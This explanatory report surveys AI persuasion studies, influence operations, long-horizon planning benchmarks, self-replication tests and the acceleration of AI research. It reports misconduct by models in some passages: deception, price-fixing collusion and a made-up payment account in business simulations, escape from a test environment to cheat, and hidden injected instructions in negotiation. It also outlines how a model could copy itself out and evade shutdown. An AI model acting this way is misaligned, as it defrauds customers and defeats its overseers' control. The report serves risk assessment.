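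Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. When recruiting, an extremist group may gain more from getting sympathisers to act than from converting opponents. A test that measures only opinions could miss an AI's ability to prompt such action.

The 2026 comparison with human experts also included a test with real money. The test compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. The 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

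Both studies show that AI can influence what people do, but the actions were small and mostly harmless. Someone who gives away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus might still refuse to send their savings to a stranger.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model instructed to use manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. Others talked to one that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

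In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative technique such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. Yet the two models often changed beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but a model may use them when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire.

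AI had the strongest effect on investment decisions and the weakest on health. On one health measure, the model did worse than the cards when it wasn't instructed to manipulate. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States. So a reassuring result in one field or country is weak evidence about another.

Google DeepMind uses a similar experiment to check whether a model has reached its critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it would be expected to add to severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 421 people talked to a model that could use manipulative techniques and 189 read cards instead. Google compared how often people in each group changed their opinions, donated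 money or signed a petition.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not significantly more effective. Neither came close to the alert threshold. A study of this size could miss a modest improvement. It also involved brief conversations between strangers, so it can't show directly how a model would perform against someone facing a crisis or a large financial decision.

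Google calls the critical level for manipulation exploratory and expects to revise it. It also expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms, leaving society some chance to defend itself. That would give more time to respond after a warning, if someone noticed the manipulation.

### What influence campaigns do with AI

Real campaigns have so far used AI more for office work than for long persuasive conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that used ChatGPT.

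The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It used ChatGPT most often to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the group also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Local employees wrote much of the centre's published material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operation recruited them through a false identity, an old method that doesn't require an unusually persuasive AI.

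The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted AI-written comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level. Some of the group's claims spread far enough to draw official denials, which shows that officials noticed them but not that voters changed their minds. The group's own reports are weaker evidence, since its members had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

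In other cases, AI saves labour. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in which users asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States.

The clearest attempt to make people act against their interests was a scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some messages with ChatGPT and used an automated chatbot to draw victims in. Automation can free scammers from writing every message themselves, but the case doesn't show that a model is better at romance scams than a person, since these scams worked long before AI.

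### Attention, cost and scale

Results from paid studies may not carry over to ordinary life because payment secures people's attention, which is the hardest thing for a campaign to get. In the comparison with expert persuaders, political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Most people would not spend that long discussing policy with an unfamiliar account, and those who would may be unusually open to persuasion. People outside a study might also hear the other side's case later, whereas the experiments measured opinions immediately after participants had heard one side.

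A common objection to paid studies is that participants simply say what they think the researchers want to hear, but the effects that lasted for months and the real signatures and donations count against this. A more serious problem is that people pay less attention outside these studies.

A campaign's effect depends on how many people agree to talk to the model, as well as on how persuasive the model is. Suppose a campaign messages a million people, 1% agree to a conversation, and the conversation raises the chance of signing a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The campaign gains 1,280 signatures. If the model were twice as persuasive, it would gain 2,560. If the same model got 5% of people to talk, it would gain 6,400.

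Cost affects how many people a campaign can reach. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for ten minutes. This pay was unusually high to give them a strong incentive, but even a poorly paid human costs far more than the few pages of text a model writes in that time. A model only as persuasive as an ordinary volunteer could therefore change politics or fraud, because its user could afford many more conversations.

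Scale matters even more when an AI needs to persuade only a few people. An AI that could recruit one person in a thousand could recruit 1,000 people by talking to a million, but a trial with 610 participants would probably not reveal that ability.

Platforms can limit the scale of AI persuasion by verifying users and removing fake accounts. These measures protect less against the company behind a popular AI assistant, or against the assistant itself if it had aims of its own. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a company that runs one already has its users' attention and could influence them by choosing which positions its model argues for.

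### Is there a ceiling?

Some evidence suggests that persuasion has a ceiling and that more capable models will gain little. People have limited attention and firm opinions. In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasiveness by just 1.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro was not detectably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was better at hacking.

Any ceiling on persuasiveness is above the level of the best human persuaders in these experiments. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments against AI was clearly more persuasive than the AI average. This fits Sam Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion in short text conversations, but we can infer little from it about speech, negotiation or friendship.

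The main argument against a ceiling is that an AI can have many conversations with the same person. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly as in the *Science* study. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each conversation would approach 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it would approach 49 points.

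This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as much as the first, which may well be wrong. By then the person will have heard the best arguments, and someone who already agrees has less left to be persuaded of. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards its position (3.7 points) than among those who leaned away (8.7 points).

A long relationship might also change how persuasion works. An AI companion someone talks to every day can learn about their fears, debts and family, and choose when to ask for something. The weak results for tailoring don't rule this out, because the models tested knew only a few facts about each person. But a long relationship also gives the person more chances to catch the AI lying, and friends or family may notice that something is wrong.

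The experiments with strangers can't settle this dispute. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test. One conversation can plausibly achieve only so much, but there is little basis for assuming that the same limit applies after a year of daily contact. Researchers could study this without much risk by randomly assigning people AI companions that favour different sides of a harmless question, then tracking their opinions for a year. It would be unethical to use the same method to test whether a companion can talk someone into giving up their savings or betraying their employer.

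## How well can AI plan and pursue goals over long periods?

By November 2026, the best public AI models could complete about half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled person more than three working days. They did worse when nobody could check the result automatically, or when people tried to exploit them. There was almost no evidence about whether a model could pursue a plan for months against opponents who adapt.

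### From long tasks to strategy

Strategic planning means choosing and revising actions towards a distant goal while others respond. A builder who follows a fixed set of drawings is doing a long task. The founder of a company has to plan strategically, because competitors cut their prices and suppliers change their terms. Researchers can test four parts of this skill separately:

- Long tasks: completing many steps that depend on one another without losing track.
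- Handling surprises: noticing that a plan has failed and finding another.
- Modelling other agents: predicting what people or other AI systems know, want and will do.
- Acquiring resources: getting money, computing power or other people's help.

A system can be very good at one part and very bad at another. For example, a chess program predicts its opponent's moves very well but can't rent a server. Most of the evidence concerns long tasks because they are the easiest part to measure.

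### How METR computes a time horizon

The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it to express AI ability in units that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

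1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. METR gives the model tools and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks.
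3. The model attempts each of the remaining tasks six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a two-hour task. For an 80% chance, t/h must be a quarter, so the task can take a person only 15 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks and could be distorted by a few faulty tasks.

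A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can also be reliable on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

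METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. They therefore test how well an AI handles one kind of surprise, as well as its endurance. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

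### From minutes to days

Most of the horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row comes from METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which used new and harder tasks.

| Released | Model | Time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
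| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| By November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | – |

Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon of public models would grow roughly tenfold in a year, from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months, but this rate is inexact because the two measurements used different sets of tasks.

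The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

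METR's horizon estimates may be too low or too high. METR ignores the times of people who fail, and including them raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would take, because its testers are new to each project and a professional usually isn't.

Long tasks are the hardest to time. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the November set raised that ceiling, but its human times are also mostly estimates. Small decisions in the analysis also affect the results more when a model can complete nearly every task in the set. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical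 mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% but barely affected older ones.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 could therefore take far less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the fast growth of 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looked, and the growth since 2025 more impressive.

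### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, and they typically don't involve anyone who bargains, competes or retaliates. Real projects usually depend on earlier conversations and other people, and the person doing the work often has to decide what a good result would be. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

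METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's own researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are improving at judgement too, but METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast.

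Data from inside AI companies suggest that models handle long tasks less well than METR's chart implies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on work assigned by its staff than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons for real work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons would be 33 and 41 times longer if they followed METR's trend.

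Part of this gap comes from how Naam made the comparison. The longer horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. METR also times newcomers, while employees know their company's code, so a job that takes an employee 16 minutes might take a newcomer hours. Some requests from staff may be impossible for anyone. But METR's results on messy work suggest that much of the gap is real. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October 2026, so the horizon for everyday work may not double every 3.6 months.

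Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None did them to the standard the group expects of its employees, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. A model that falls short of this standard can still save an employee a lot of time, but the gap matters more when the model works alone, because nobody is there to correct a poor decision before the next steps build on it.

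### Running a business

Running a business at a profit requires keeping track of orders for months, recovering from mistakes and bargaining with suppliers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated this in early 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which each model ran a vending machine with $500 in starting cash. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread a delivery date, tried to sell stock that had not arrived and never recovered.

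Andon Labs later made the simulation harder by adding dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and running it for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make around $63,000. These scores are a minimum for what AI can do in late 2026, because several generations of stronger models have appeared since.

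Opus 4.6 made some of its money through deception and collusion. It promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its competitors to fix prices. These tactics require some understanding of what the other side believes and wants. However, the suppliers and competitors were also AI models, and may have been easier to fool than people.

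Real customers were harder to handle. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and took orders, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. By the end of the year, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the weekly losses. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar AI-run shop, they talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console.

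The model's main weakness in these shops was trusting people who wanted something from it. Models with longer time horizons may still have this weakness, because METR measures time horizons on tasks that don't involve dishonest customers.

### Games and negotiation

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016. In those games both players see the whole board and have no reason to talk. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, is closer to politics. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games against people who did not know they were facing an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program built for Diplomacy, so its success did not show that a general chatbot could do the same.

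Hidden information no longer reliably stops specialised systems from outplaying people either. In Stratego, a war game, players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces, and earlier, expensive AI systems had failed to match the best humans. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego*, Sokota and colleagues (2025) reported a system that played far better than the top humans after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. The method carries over only partly to goals such as a corporate takeover or a coup, because a system can't practise them millions of times as it can a game.

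Researchers have studied negotiation between AI systems more than negotiation between AI and people. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm negotiators reached more agreements, as in human negotiation, while dominant ones claimed a larger share of the value. In one tactic, which does not work on people, a model hid instructions in its messages to make the other model reveal its position. Little is known about how well a leading model would bargain with an experienced human over several weeks with real money at stake.

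### Teams of agents

Many copies of a model can work on one project at the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In about two weeks, and for about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. A researcher designed the tests the copies used to check their work. Towards the end, the new features they added often broke old ones. By the autumn, OpenAI was using groups of agents to search the Linux kernel for security flaws.

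Teams of agents make long projects less dependent on how long one model can work well, because an agent can leave notes for the next one and a fresh copy can take over when another gets stuck. But the agents in both projects shared a goal and had a reliable way to check their progress. A team pursuing a vaguer aim, such as winning an election, would have no quick test of whether its last step had helped, so adding agents would not necessarily improve its plan.

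### Getting resources and staying online

An AI system operating independently of people would need computers to run on and money to pay for them. It would also have to keep copies of itself running after people tried to shut them down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for these abilities with RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on another machine, and keeping it running there.

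AISI's first results, from April 2025, covered seven models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counted as a success if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts. This rule is generous, since a model with a 7% chance on each attempt would pass about half the time. Models were good at dealing with cloud computing providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks, install copies of themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines.

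Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI cautions that models achieved this only in controlled, simplified environments. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, when GPT-5 was among the leading models. METR's time horizons have grown more than sevenfold since then, so current models would probably do considerably better.

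RepliBench tests the steps one at a time, but an escaping model would have to complete them all. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps and could not retry, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Retries would help, but failed attempts risk attracting attention. An easier route is for an agent to leave the weights where they are, copy only its instructions and tools to a new machine, and pay for access to a company's model, though the company can close the account.

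Here too, a model's ability to replicate itself is separate from its propensity to do so. In January 2026, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* reported that AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were looking for help with cheating, not for somewhere to run copies of themselves.

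### Which parts have arrived

Models can now handle long tasks when software can check the result, and they can recover from technical problems along the way. They can also acquire resources in simple settings, for example by renting computing power or running a modest simulated business. Specialised systems can outplay people in games with fixed rules, including one that involves bargaining. Models appear weakest at dealing with real people who lie or change their demands, although most of the evidence comes from 2025 models.

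No good test exists for whether an AI system can combine its skills to pursue a broad goal for months against capable people who notice what it is doing and respond. This matters because strategic skill may count for more than any other ability in a takeover. Part of the difficulty is that models improve while a long test runs. If a test lasts a year and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models will have horizons about ten times as long as the tested model's when it ends. Simulations are faster, but AI models play the other side in most of them, and a plan that works on a simulated supplier may fail with a human one.

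Testers also can't let an AI system try to seize real power, so they need a harmless goal that competitors still want badly enough to fight for. They could, for example, have several AI systems and several human teams run small firms in the same real market for three months, with equal budgets and full freedom to respond to one another. The test would need a fairly large number of firms, because luck can decide which of a handful survives its first three months.

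## How much of AI research can AI do?

By November 2026, AI could do much of the programming in AI research but could not yet carry out the most important parts without people. METR nevertheless judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration. Researchers disagree about how much further AI can speed up the work before something else limits the pace.

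### The feedback loop

AI researchers look for better ways to build and train models. They think of a change, write the code, try it on a small model and, if it works, use it in a large one. If an existing model helps with these steps, the company finishes the next model sooner, and that model can help even more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback loop into three stages:

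1. A more capable model does more research work, or better work.
2. That work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model.

The loop will not necessarily keep speeding up, because improvements become harder to find. Suppose one step of progress takes a year and doubles the speed of research. If the next step needs the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the first five steps together take less than two years. But if each step needs twice as much work as the last, every step still takes a year. Some economic models give results closer to the first case. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, reports that these models predict automation could compress many years of progress into months.

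Faster AI research could bring the other dangerous capabilities forward together, because many improvements in training make a model better at almost everything. It would also shorten the time between them. A nine-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about seven months to cross at the current rate, and would take about three and a half months at twice that rate. Faster research would probably speed up hacking more than weapons production, which still needs slow laboratory work. Better AI would help defenders too, but people would have less time to put new defences in place.

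In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two dangers of rapid automated research. The research could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people stay in control of it, and the AI systems doing it could start a catastrophe if they have dangerous goals of their own.

### What would count as automation

AI research might count as automated when AI can replace the researchers, or when AI has greatly sped up progress. Either would meet Anthropic's threshold, and either can happen without the other. A company might automate nearly all of its researchers' tasks but gain little speed, because it spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Another might double its pace without replacing anyone, because each researcher directs dozens of AI agents.

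Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it takes roughly a tenfold increase. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. In Anthropic's example, where each normally brings a threefold gain a year, doubling the pace takes an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better methods must supply a 27-fold gain, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra's own figure for this step is two to three times the normal rate.
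2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, progress grows with the square root of the work. Finding methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staying at the higher pace takes more and more work, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

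A tenfold increase in this sense is much more than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes for everyone else. The estimate is very uncertain, and the second step depends heavily on how well extra work can make up for a shortage of computing power.

### What tests and surveys have found

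A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as an assistant who is a very good mid-career engineer. To test whether Astra had reached this level, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from research, and it solved 78% of them. OpenAI also tested how well Astra could train small models. It concluded that Astra's results were below those it considers a sign of the High level.

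Fixing bugs and training small models both suit current AI models. A bug has a definite cause and a small model trains quickly, so it soon becomes clear whether an attempt has worked. Neither task requires deciding which research project deserves months of computing time, so a model could do very well on these tests and still be unable to run a research programme.

AI has done worse on tests that require original work. Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether AI can automate AI research, and Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports early evidence that it can't yet. Models also failed to design useful AI tests for Kinniment and colleagues.

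Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February risk report. The model could do long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was "far from" able to fully automate research in any key field, and rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own tests of AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

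METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown it. The survey was too small, gave people too few answers to choose from and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR agreed because of other evidence, such as its tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field since its release.

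METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. By August, Anthropic was reporting a significant acceleration, although people were still doing important parts of the work.

Surveys have given some very high estimates of how much AI helps. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally told the company that its internal models made them about 12 times as productive. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's heaviest users, the median estimate was two times and the average more than three, according to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. Wunan doubts even those figures, because METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

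Faster work is also not necessarily more valuable. If AI makes charts easy to produce, a researcher may make 50 instead of five and feel ten times as productive, even though the extra 45 add little. The figure of 12 is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but both are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence of acceleration comes from METR's work inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

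METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress, comparing the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation, using Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
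| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, in which case the main calculation overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make comparisons with them misleading.

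Unreleased models made the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had earlier put the figure at about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Outsiders who saw only the public models could have argued that Anthropic had made one large jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace, so they could have missed much of the acceleration while it was happening.

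The scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far they reflect ability in ordinary work. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR has stronger evidence that the acceleration happened than that AI caused it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, along with important measurements of its own research, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

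Publishing this evidence would have let other experts check METR's reasoning, though it might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that split.

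In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more informative confidential version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

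METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This seems right, since METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3, and nobody can measure precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute to them. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

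A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may have become much more useful to Google between the assessment and the interview, or it could have been a major source of progress without raising the overall pace if other sources were slowing down. But Google also had reasons to stress different things in the report and the interview. In a safety report, a finding of significant acceleration could bring a company closer to its own thresholds. In an interview, describing AI that helps build its successors makes the company look more advanced. The report is better evidence because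 Google had to explain how it reached its conclusion.

Google's and METR's findings could both be right, because Google and Anthropic may have progressed at different rates. Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents, which are especially useful in AI research, and its staff may have started relying on them earlier. The companies also measure capability with different indexes, which could explain the difference instead. If METR could make the same assessment at Google, it would help show which explanation is right.

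### Computing power, experiments and judgement

When AI speeds up only part of a research project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster but leaves the other half unchanged. The project would then take 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, a speed-up of two. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3.

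Writing code quickly is not enough to automate research. Researchers still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments, which use expensive computing power.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they can do more of whatever has become cheap. A researcher who used to think for a week before choosing one idea to code may now have AI code ten and see which works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this kind of substitution:

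progress in methods ∝ (research work)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With this formula, ten times as much research work with no extra computing power would make progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If work and computing power could not replace each other at all, the extra work would achieve almost nothing.

The pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, while Davidson assumes that computing power kept growing at the same rate. Davidson argues that this rules out the strictest view of the computing bottleneck, in which research can't go much faster unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson has seen some economists endorse that view. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow research later, when AI has sped up the other work even more.

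Tadepalli's argument weakens this conclusion. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train Anthropic's models, but experiments use computing power too. If AI made researchers several times as productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them several times as much computing power for testing ideas. If both inputs to the formula rise by the same factor, research work accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and computing power for 45%. Multiplying the 80% that METR attributes to AI by 0.55 leaves 44%. Tadepalli concludes that limiting computing power for research would be a good way to regulate AI development.

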